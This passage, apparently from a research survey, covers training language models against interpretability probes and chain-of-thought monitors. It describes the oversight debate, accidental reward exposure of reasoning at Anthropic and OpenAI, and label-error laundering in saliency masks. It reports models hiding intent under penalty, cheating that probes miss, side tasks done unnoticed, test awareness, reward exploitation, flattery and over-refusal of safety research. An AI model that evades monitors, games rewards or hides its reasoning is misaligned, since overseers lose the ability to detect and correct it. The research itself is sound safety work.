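The original model's responses were toxic 22 to 23 percent of the time. DPO reduced this rate, while the penalty only slightly limited the increase caused by training on toxic text.

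With the one-probe penalty, retraining the probe clearly improved detection, raising the AUC from 0.942 to 0.973. The model's activations still contained the information about toxicity, but the old probe detected it slightly less well. After DPO, retrained probes were no better than the held-out ones, and after DPO with the text classifier they were clearly worse. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining usually restores detection, but their DPO results don't support this.

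Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the probes because the model has to distinguish responses that the probes scored differently. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes were never applied to the model while it was changing. Neither idea fully explains why the text classifier did more damage. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since they ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on only 100 comments.

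AUC can also fail to reflect a problem for monitoring, because it depends only on how the responses rank. If training lowers every score by the same amount, AUC doesn't change, but fewer toxic responses reach a fixed alarm threshold. Wehner and Fritz believe the penalty had this kind of effect, and that resetting the threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

Resetting the threshold and retraining a probe both require new labels. A text classifier can easily supply these for toxicity, but they are much harder to get for deception, where developers most want a probe. The same classifier also labeled the probes' examples and graded the final model, so any kind of toxicity it overlooked could be missing from both the training signal and the results.

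### Finding unwanted concepts in preference data

Probes measure concepts that a developer picks in advance. Bhalla and colleagues used SAE features to look for concepts that a model might learn by accident from a preference dataset. They studied Dolci, an open dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer.

They first grouped SAE features that tend to be active together. For each pair of answers, a score u measures how much more often a group of features appears in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. For answers on a given topic, they then calculated

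Δ = average u on this topic − average u elsewhere

A large positive Δ means that the data favor the concept more on this topic than on others. A similar calculation that starts from the type of prompt can distinguish, for example, between data that reward refusing dangerous requests and data that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation for the whole dataset and 58 percent for particular types of prompt. The same SAE supplied the predictions and measured the changes, so a concept it failed to represent would be missing from both. Separate tests confirmed some of the findings. Training on the data made the model comply with more harmful requests, flatter users who asked about physics, and add made-up links.

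Bhalla and colleagues then compared four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so the model has less need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the prompt during training and leaves this request out afterwards.
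- Filtering removes the parts of the data that express the concept.

To test these methods, the researchers planted five traits (cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of mentioning goblins) in 5 percent of the training prompts. All four methods could reduce the traits, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad ones such as cheerfulness, which no particular word expresses. The researchers found each trait's direction using examples generated with GPT-4.1-mini, and used the related GPT-4.1 to evaluate the results. If both models shared an error about what counts as overconfidence, the experiment would be unlikely to reveal it.

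Formatting provided a more objective test because a program can count bold text, tables and emoji. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall. Linear probes trained to detect one kind of formatting often responded to elaborate formatting in general, so using a probe for bold text could also reduce tables and emoji. Training with an inaccurate concept label can therefore remove behavior it was not meant to change. SAE features had fewer unintended effects, but they removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because several features each cover part of it.

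Training on Dolci had made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made them refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model along a refusal direction while it trained on the chosen answers. Afterwards, adding the same direction to its activations had less effect than before. Recomputing the direction from the trained model only partly restored the effect. They suggest that the model learned to work around the steering because the data rewarded the opposite behavior. Steering on the rejected answers instead preserved the direction better.

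All the methods had difficulty with behavior tied to particular prompts. Of four such behaviors, only made-up links showed a statistically reliable reduction, even with the best method for each. Flattery in answers about physics, for example, may be hard to separate from flattery that a model has learned elsewhere.

### Spreading a reward over words

Attributions can also determine which words in an answer receive the reward. Usually, a reward model gives one score to a completed answer, as *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes. The language model must then learn from many examples which parts of its answers led to the score.

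Attention-based credit divides the score among tokens in proportion to the attention each one gets from the reward model's last layer. *SCAR* (2025) points out that attention weights can't be negative, so this method has difficulty penalizing the words that made an answer worse. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed that attention also isn't a direct measure of influence.

The method in *SCAR* uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings. The answer is first split into segments. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the segments. Suppose an answer has segments A and B, and the reward model gives no text 0, A alone 1, B alone 3 and both together 6:

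value of A = ½[(1 − 0) + (6 − 3)] = 2

value of B = ½[(3 − 0) + (6 − 1)] = 4

The values add up to the full score of 6. Dividing the reward this way speeds up training and leads to higher final reward scores than either attention-based credit or a single reward at the end. A higher reward score can mean that the model writes better or that it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, an accurate attribution will give most of the credit to the flattering sentence. The total reward does not change, but the language model can learn much faster which sentence earned it. Computing Shapley values also requires scoring answers with segments missing, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score these inaccurately.

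The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a related method called RED, which fits a linear probe to a reward model's internal activations to estimate how much each token contributes. The probe may reproduce the reward model's mistakes and also introduce its own by decoding the activations incorrectly.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use gradients instead. Their reward model scores each step of a solution to a problem. A token's influence Iᵢ is the change in the step's score R when a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaces it. Measuring this directly would mean running the reward model once per token, so they approximate it with

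Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

where eᵢ and e₀ are the numerical representations of the token and the padding token, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ. The token's reward is then

R × (1 + ηwᵢ), where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ|Iⱼ|

Here wᵢ is the token's share of the total influence in the step, and η is usually 0.5. In a step that scores −0.8, a token with 60 percent of the influence receives −0.8 × 1.3 = −1.04, and a token with 10 percent receives −0.84.

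Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 53.8 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0 percent when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. The gain combines the benefit of scoring each step with any benefit from dividing the score among tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attributions helped.

Because the formula uses the absolute value of Iᵢ, it can penalize the wrong token. If a step is mostly wrong but contains a correct number that raised its score, that number still gets an extra penalty. A version that took the sign into account performed worse, possibly because positive and negative influences within a step rarely balance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient attributions can be noisy, so they give every token the step's full score as a baseline and cap each token at 1.5 times that score. This limits the damage from a bad attribution,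 but a wrong step score still affects every token.

### Training models to describe internals

Interpretability results can also serve as the answers that a language model learns to give. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
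- How would the output change if activations from another input replaced those at a particular point?
- How would the output change if certain words were missing from the input?

The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. For questions about features, they were descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically generated labels for SAE features. For the other questions, the researchers made the change and recorded the result.

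The main test used 1,550 features that the models had not seen in training. A language model scored how closely each new description matched the Neuronpedia label. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59, and asking Llama to describe the feature without fine-tuning it scored 40. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that models are better at explaining themselves than other models. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well as the copy, so having similar internal features may be enough to explain them well.

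A high score here means the description agrees with the label, whether or not the label is right. If a feature responds to both cities and rivers but its label mentions only cities, a model that learns to leave out rivers would score better than one that describes the feature fully. The scoring is also imperfect, since the language model that compared the descriptions agreed with people 81 percent of the time.

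Li and colleagues also scored descriptions by how well they predict a feature's activity, rather than by comparing them with the labels. A simulator model reads a description and predicts where the feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The fine-tuned copy's descriptions scored 45.1, slightly higher than the labels' 43.3. The copy may therefore have corrected some errors in its training labels, as models trained on imperfect labels sometimes do. However, the simulator had also been trained on Neuronpedia labels, so a pattern common to many of them could affect this score too.

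Training on measured results avoids the mistakes that come from misnaming a feature, but the results depend on the experiment's design. Removing words can leave an unnatural sentence, and the tested model may respond to the odd wording instead of the missing information. A model trained on such results would learn to predict that response and could present it as an explanation of how the tested model processed the original sentence.

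The fine-tuned models also describe the original Llama, whose parameters stayed fixed, rather than themselves. Fine-tuning changes a model's internals, so an accurate description of the original may not be true of the copy that produced it. Using such a model to explain its own behavior would require new measurements on the fine-tuned version.

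## The dispute over training on the tools used for oversight

Developers can use a probe to train a model or to check a finished one. Researchers disagree about whether a probe that helped train a model can still be used to check that model, and about how much developers would lose if it couldn't.

### The case for a held-out test

Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on examples kept out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned the task. Some argue that developers should keep interpretability tools out of training for the same reason. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts works against interpretability, because it produces some better thoughts but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

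Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes this warning and turns it into a rule. If a model produces output X by method M, and developers inspect M with technique T, they should train only on X, never on M or T, because T is how they detect misbehavior. OpenAI provided some evidence for this concern in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and made the model hide its intent.

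The rule against training on oversight tools is hard to follow strictly, even if nobody puts a probe's score into a reward. A developer who uses a probe to find a problem, changes the training data and then tests again is favoring models that pass the probe. Mowshowitz counts every such use as training pressure. The OpenAI researchers he quotes raised a similar concern about fixing only the loopholes their monitor could find, although they had not seen evidence of harm from it.

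### The argument in numbers

Suppose that 20 percent of the models a developer might produce are bad, meaning that they would deceive the people who rely on them. The developer checks each model with a probe that 10 percent of bad models and 95 percent of good ones pass. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of the 200 bad ones and 760 of the 800 good ones pass, so

P(bad | pass) = 20 / (20 + 760) = 2.6 percent

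Now suppose the developer trains against the probe, and the training makes no bad model good but lets 90 percent of them pass. Then

P(bad | pass) = 180 / (180 + 760) = 19 percent

A pass now barely changes the estimated risk from the initial 20 percent. A failure is also weaker evidence that a model is bad. Before, 180 of the 220 models that failed were bad, or 82 percent. Afterwards, only 20 of 60 would be, or 33 percent.

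This is the worst case for training on the probe, because it assumes that training removes no bad models. If 90 percent of bad models pass, training would have to cut the share of bad models from 20 percent to 2.7 percent for a pass to be as reassuring as one from the held-out probe. If the share fell further, training on the probe would be the safer choice, even though the probe would miss most of the remaining bad models.

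Repeated testing can also weaken the probe without any direct training on it. Suppose the developer makes a small change after each failure that leaves a bad model bad but gives it another 10 percent chance of passing. Within ten attempts, 65 percent of bad models will pass, along with nearly all the good ones, and a model that passes will have a 14 percent chance of being bad. Discarding each failed model and training a new one independently would keep that chance at 2.6 percent, but this is expensive when a training run is large.

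### Whether internals differ from behavior

Goodfire used probes to reward Gemma for fixing false claims. It calls its broader plan "intentional design" and expects it to help align a model's training process. Critics objected that this would make tools needed for oversight unreliable. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered them in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He defends the research but does not claim that developers should already use the results in their most advanced models.

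Nanda points out that all training pushes a model to score well on an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers accept this for behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify in terms of internals. For example, a developer might want to reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, and not just because it knows that someone is watching, but its behavior alone may not reveal its reasons.

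He also questions how much developers have to lose. In February 2026 he did not trust any existing lie detector for language models, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. In the example above, if 80 percent of bad models could pass the probe before any training, a pass would lower the risk only from 20 to 17 percent. Developers would lose little by giving up such a weak test, although they might still want to protect it while researchers improve it.

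A commenter replied that the important difference is whether any detector is left out of training. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If a developer trains on activations and the signs of trouble disappear, the model may only have learned to represent the trouble differently, and the developer has no deeper level to check.

Nanda answers that interpretability is not a single technique. If training breaks a linear probe, a more flexible probe or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. He also expects developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. In the example, if no bad models had become good but the new probe worked as well as the old one originally did, the risk after a pass would return to 2.6 percent. If the training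 had also taught half of the bad models to pass the new probe, the risk would be 12 percent. His reply therefore depends on whether training that defeats one tool also defeats the others, which researchers can measure only by training against one and testing the rest.

Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, since this pushes the model toward activations that no probe can read easily. He expects less damage from training on matters unrelated to safety, such as avoiding needless error handling in code. These are his guesses, and he wants experiments to test them.

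Commenters also disagree about who should have to provide the evidence. The same commenter expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it leads models to hide their reasoning, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda thinks such a demonstration would be easy to produce, but adds that it would also have to show that the damaged tool was important. He doubted that leading developers would train on internals soon, because they would have to change their training systems. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days.

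### Whether misbehavior falls faster than detection

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) accepts Yudkowsky's warning but argues that methods differ in how quickly they reduce misbehavior and how quickly they damage the tool. For example, if a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating, few of the other 16 are probably undetected cheating, so rewarding those attempts mostly reinforces honest work.

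The same reasoning suggests where the improvement might stop. Suppose a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 attempts and the probe catches 450 of these. If training eliminates everything the probe flags and leaves the mix of other attempts unchanged, cheating will fall from 50 percent of attempts to about 9 percent (50 of every 550), but the probe will catch none of what remains. If cheating scores higher on the task than honest work, further training will make this undetected cheating more common.

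The probe must therefore be accurate at the start, and either honest work must be able to earn about as much reward as undetected cheating or training must stop before the difference matters. The essay concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligent model deliberately trying to defeat the probe.

In the essay, Nanda is more pessimistic about making the probe part of the loss, so that gradients pass through it, than about using its score only as a reward, because changing the activations slightly is easier than changing a complicated behavior. A commenter on the essay expects reinforcement learning to be worse, because it would teach the model something that works against many probes, while gradients would fool just the one. The small experiments so far, including one in which Goodfire found that its probes still worked after training against a frozen copy, can't settle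 this for larger models.

The dispute also concerns timing. One commenter on the March essay suggests training against a tool only after it has lost most of its value as a held-out test. The essay's author would rather do so early, while the model is less capable and its goals are still forming. Training against the tool early leaves the developer without a useful held-out test for the rest of development, unless they have another tool.

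### Keeping the reward away from what it reads

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a differently designed AI could avoid the most obvious form of the problem.

His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and they can't see it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a person's learned model of the world, so the brain already trains on something like an interpretability tool. In his account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently:

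- Beliefs change to predict the world better.
- Desires change in response to reward.
- The reward system reads beliefs but does not directly update them.

Training a language model on a probe's score can change the same parameters that produce the activations the probe reads. By contrast, a person's discomfort at the thought of a friend suffering may make them want to help, but it doesn't directly train them to stop recognizing suffering.

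About a week after publishing the essay, Byrnes added a qualification. Separating beliefs from desires removes the direct pressure to create a plan for deceiving people without triggering the probe. But if the system already has such a plan and happens to try it, the reward will make the plan more common. Byrnes also thinks that people sometimes learn to avoid their own social reactions, so he doesn't regard the brain as proof that the design is safe.

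His reply requires an AI with parts that developers can identify and update separately. One commenter proposes gradient routing, which limits a training signal to chosen parameters, but adds that a language model may have no parameters responsible only for desires. Goodfire's frozen copy provides some separation, although the trained model still writes the text that the copy reads.

### How deep a property the tool reads

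Others argue that the risk depends on how much a model would lose by hiding what the tool detects. The Countdown probe relied partly on stock phrases, which a model can easily add to wrong answers. A tool that read information a model needed for planning would be harder to fool, because disguising it would make the model worse at planning.

This could justify training on some tools and not on others, but the developer would have to know beforehand which kind a tool was. The Countdown experiment showed that high accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish this. The amount of reward that misbehavior brings also matters. A model may learn to hide highly rewarded misbehavior even if doing so considerably reduces its ability, while a weaker tool might be enough to steer a model away from a habit that brings little reward.

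### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers who want to keep an oversight tool out of training can still train on it by accident. The best-documented cases involve the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. These cases are evidence of how hard it is to keep oversight and training apart. They don't show how a probe would respond to training, because a chain of thought is readable text rather than internal activations.

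Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards see the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only tasks that involved using a computer through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the affected rewards came from models that judge answers, so the training could have favored reasoning that merely looked better.

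Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed, the success rate in cases with long chains of thought rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, so the increase can't be attributed to the error. In a separate test on mathematics problems, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, which is evidence against a hidden code in that kind of reasoning.

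Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). One is the 8 percent case. In another, a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

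Redwood speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8 percent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that the inspection misses all of them is about 0.02 percent. If an error affects only 0.01 percent of episodes, that chance is 99 percent. Redwood therefore also proposes an automated check that changes only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

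Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the article, doubts that the incidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that ordinary training on answers has a larger effect, because the models don't sharply distinguish their reasoning from their answers.

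Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently not grading chains of thought during training. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, ran it on past training and found that some of its graders had been given chains of thought. Redwood reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) that, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a standard measure of how well the model's reasoning reveals its behavior stayed about the same.

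Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still saw roughly a 3 percent chance that the models had learned not to mention troubling things such as misaligned goals. If such statements were very rare, penalizing them would hardly change the average results. The training run might still be large enough for the model to learn to leave them out, and the developer could then lose evidence of the problem.

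A model can also learn reasoning habits from an older model. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code would not remove a habit passed on this way, and the transcripts would look like ordinary training data.

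### What laboratories do now

As of April 2026, Anthropic says it does not train directly against monitors that read chains of thought or activations. Besides the 8 percent error, it lists one exception: filters with access to chains of thought selected some of the older transcripts used in training. It also does not train directly on its alignment audits or on the monitors it uses after release.

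Its staff do act on what these tools find, so the separation is not complete. To limit the pressure this creates, Anthropic divides the work into three parts, much as researchers divide a dataset:

- Audits and monitoring reveal a problem and serve as the final test.
- A simple, fixed evaluation recreates the problem, and staff use it to compare possible fixes.
- The training data for the fix come from a different set of situations.

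Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance in other safety data, where certain stylistic features had become associated with refusing. They corrected the imbalance without training on safety-research requests, so those requests could still serve as a test. Anthropic left some other problems alone because it had not studied their causes closely enough.

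Checking a model's internals can reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that interpretability tools found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioral testing, although it had not written this down.

OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its system for monitoring its models for misalignment, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people handle the response. In 2025 the company recommended against strong training pressure on chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended more broadly, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that developers consider how each decision affects what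 the reasoning reveals. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun discussing this in the reports they publish with new models.

Some researchers want to train for readable reasoning instead of just protecting it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward chains of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The training doesn't use a monitor's score, so a developer can still hold out a monitor to check the result. But reasoning that predicts an answer well doesn't necessarily show why the model gave it.

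Written reasoning may also become less useful for oversight even if developers never train against it. Wang, Low and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. They expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Developers would then depend more on probes and other internal tools, and would lose more if training made those tools unreliable.

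## How inherited errors escape evaluation, and which tests find them

A test set reveals an inherited error only if its labels don't contain that error. If the training and test labels both come from the same teacher model, the student model is scored as correct when it repeats the teacher's mistakes. This is easy to overlook because the mistakes look like ordinary labels.

### From heat map to test label

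In the boat example, the error about water loses its visible origin in stages:

1. An engineer computes a heat map for each photograph. Anyone who looks at the map can see that the water is bright.
2. A threshold turns the map into a mask. Pixels that barely passed the threshold now look the same as the brightest ones.
3. The engineer saves the mask as a label file, in the same format as a hand-drawn outline. Unless someone adds them, the file doesn't include the name of the classifier, the attribution method or the threshold.
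4. Another team downloads the files, combines them with other labels and splits the collection at random into training and test sets.
5. The team trains a student on one set and scores it on the other.

The random split keeps the test photographs out of the student's training data, but the labels in both sets contain the same mistake about water.

The early stages are common in research. In 2021, *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* used saliency maps from a tuberculosis classifier to generate masks. One map correctly highlighted disease in the upper right lung but also marked a few healthy spots in the upper left. The paper describes such false alarms as useful because they would prompt a radiologist to look again, but that benefit disappears once the spots are part of a training mask.

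The effect on scores can be large. Suppose a boat covers 1,000 pixels. The teacher marks 900 of them, plus 600 pixels of water. One student marks 870 of those boat pixels and 580 of those water pixels. Another marks all 1,000 boat pixels and no water.

| Mask | Boat pixels | Water pixels | IoU with the teacher's mask | IoU with the true outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 900 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
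| Student that copies the water | 870 | 580 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Perfect student | 1,000 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The first student shares 1,450 pixels with the teacher's mask of 1,500, so its IoU against that mask is 1,450 / 1,500, or 0.97. Its IoU against the true outline is 870 / (1,000 + 580), or 0.55. A team that tested on the teacher's masks would choose this student, which labels water as boat, over the perfect student.

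Wu, Gonzales Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation via Distillation*, measured a gap of this kind. They trained a student model to label the points in indoor laser scans, for which few hand-made labels exist. An existing image model labeled camera pictures of the same rooms, and the researchers transferred those labels to the laser points as pseudo-labels. They used the pseudo-labels for both training and testing, then labeled 1,720 scans by hand as a check. The student's mIoU reached 56 percent against the pseudo-labels but only about 36 percent against the hand-made labels. The pseudo-labels came from a segmentation model's ordinary output, not from heat maps, and some errors may come from matching pictures to scans. The hand-labeled scans cover a single building, so the gap could differ elsewhere.

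Wu and colleagues explained where their labels came from and reported both scores, so they did not launder errors. None of these studies documents error laundering in a deployed system. This is only weak evidence that laundering is rare, because laundering removes the records an investigator would need to find it.

### Independent labels

Labels made by people are not always a good test. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong on average across ten popular computer-vision datasets. For ImageNet's validation images, the figure is about 6 percent. Even a few wrong test labels can change which model scores best.

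Inherited errors escaped evaluation in a comparison on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) compared object detectors trained on pseudo-labels with detectors trained on KITTI's original human labels. The detectors trained on pseudo-labels scored significantly worse when tested on the original labels, but better when tested on a more rigorous set that includes more objects. The average precision of one detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 78 percent on the original labels to 22 percent on the more rigorous set.

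A plausible explanation is that the original training and test labels leave out the same objects, so a detector trained on those labels is marked correct when it misses those objects too. If so, human labels can produce the same false confidence as a teacher model's masks. A good test needs labels whose mistakes differ from those in the training data, whether people or a model made the labels.

*MedicalPatchNet* trained a chest X-ray classifier on labels from an automated tool but tested how well the classifier located disease against separate ground-truth outlines. Errors in the automated labels could still affect the classifier, but they couldn't carry over into the outlines used to check it.

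### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Those outlines come from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), which used them to test seven saliency methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own for comparison. The comparison matters because experts also disagree about where a finding begins and ends, so an overlap below 100 percent doesn't by itself show that a map is poor.

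Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its mIoU was 26.6 percent lower than the radiologists' on average, and 76.2 percent lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one X-ray. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did for two findings. One was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), for which its overlap was 56 percent higher.

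The classifier accurately detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but its maps for these devices had an mIoU of only 0.163. This is another case in which an accurate classifier produced maps unfit for use as labels. The comparison used only X-rays in which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so masks made from all its detections would probably be worse.

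Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the poor overlap came from the classifier or the saliency method. Low overlap is enough reason not to use a map as an outline. But a faithful map can overlap poorly, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes, so finding out what the classifier relies on requires other tests.

### Whether a map depends on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests of whether a saliency map reflects anything a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a saliency method explains what a network has learned, the maps should differ in both tests.

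Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were random. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same, as did maps that combine it with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

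Such a map might make a better training mask than a faithful one, but it would hide a boat classifier's reliance on water. Adebayo and colleagues mention that other researchers had already used Guided Backpropagation in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

Looking at the maps could not reliably replace the tests. With two other methods, a bird remained visible in the maps after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values had changed so much that their ranking no longer correlated with the original ranking.

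Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight-randomization test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Developers should therefore run these tests on the data for which the maps will serve as labels. A method that passes can still highlight the wrong region, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the model.

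### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests, like the one used on the clothing classifiers, are stricter. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied one to a detector of AI-generated product-review photographs. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and compared the effect with that of blurring random regions.

Twelve of fifteen attribution methods beat a random map on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area. The other three, all related to Grad-CAM, failed on those photographs and on 60 fully generated images. CAMs may still work in other settings, since this detector was a vision transformer and signs of AI generation can be spread over a whole picture, but these failures are a reason to test a CAM before training on it.

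The researchers also knew which area the editing tool had been instructed to change, so they could measure how much each map overlapped with it. This overlap measure and the deletion test gave very different rankings.

| Map | Drop in the detector's score, compared with a random map | Overlap with the edited area (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.183 |
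| Blob in the center of the image | 0.037 | 0.462 |
| Random | – | 0.170 |

Occlusion, which hides parts of an image one at a time and records the effect, clearly identified areas that mattered to the detector. The central blob, which is the same for every picture and uses no model, overlapped the edited area much better. Edits tend to be near the center, so a map can score well by highlighting the center. The blob's 0.037 advantage in the deletion test is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

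The deletion test also has weaknesses. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than a random one on that version. Replacing the deleted regions with an average color instead of a blur reversed the result for one family of methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also warns that results depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them and which class's confidence is measured. A developer can run several versions of the test and trust only the differences that appear in all of them.

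### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps help someone who doesn't already know about a shortcut. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model switch to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time. Models that switched less than 10 percent of the time served as the comparison.

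The table shows how closely gradient maps of tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag to almost the same degree whether or not the model relied on it. In the dog photographs, they matched the tag slightly better for the model that didn't rely on it. A developer who trusted these maps might penalize a model for a shortcut it had never learned. Reliance on a blurred background was also hard to detect with these methods, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

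If a cue such as a tag appears in only some images, someone who doesn't suspect it may inspect only images without it, where no map can highlight it.

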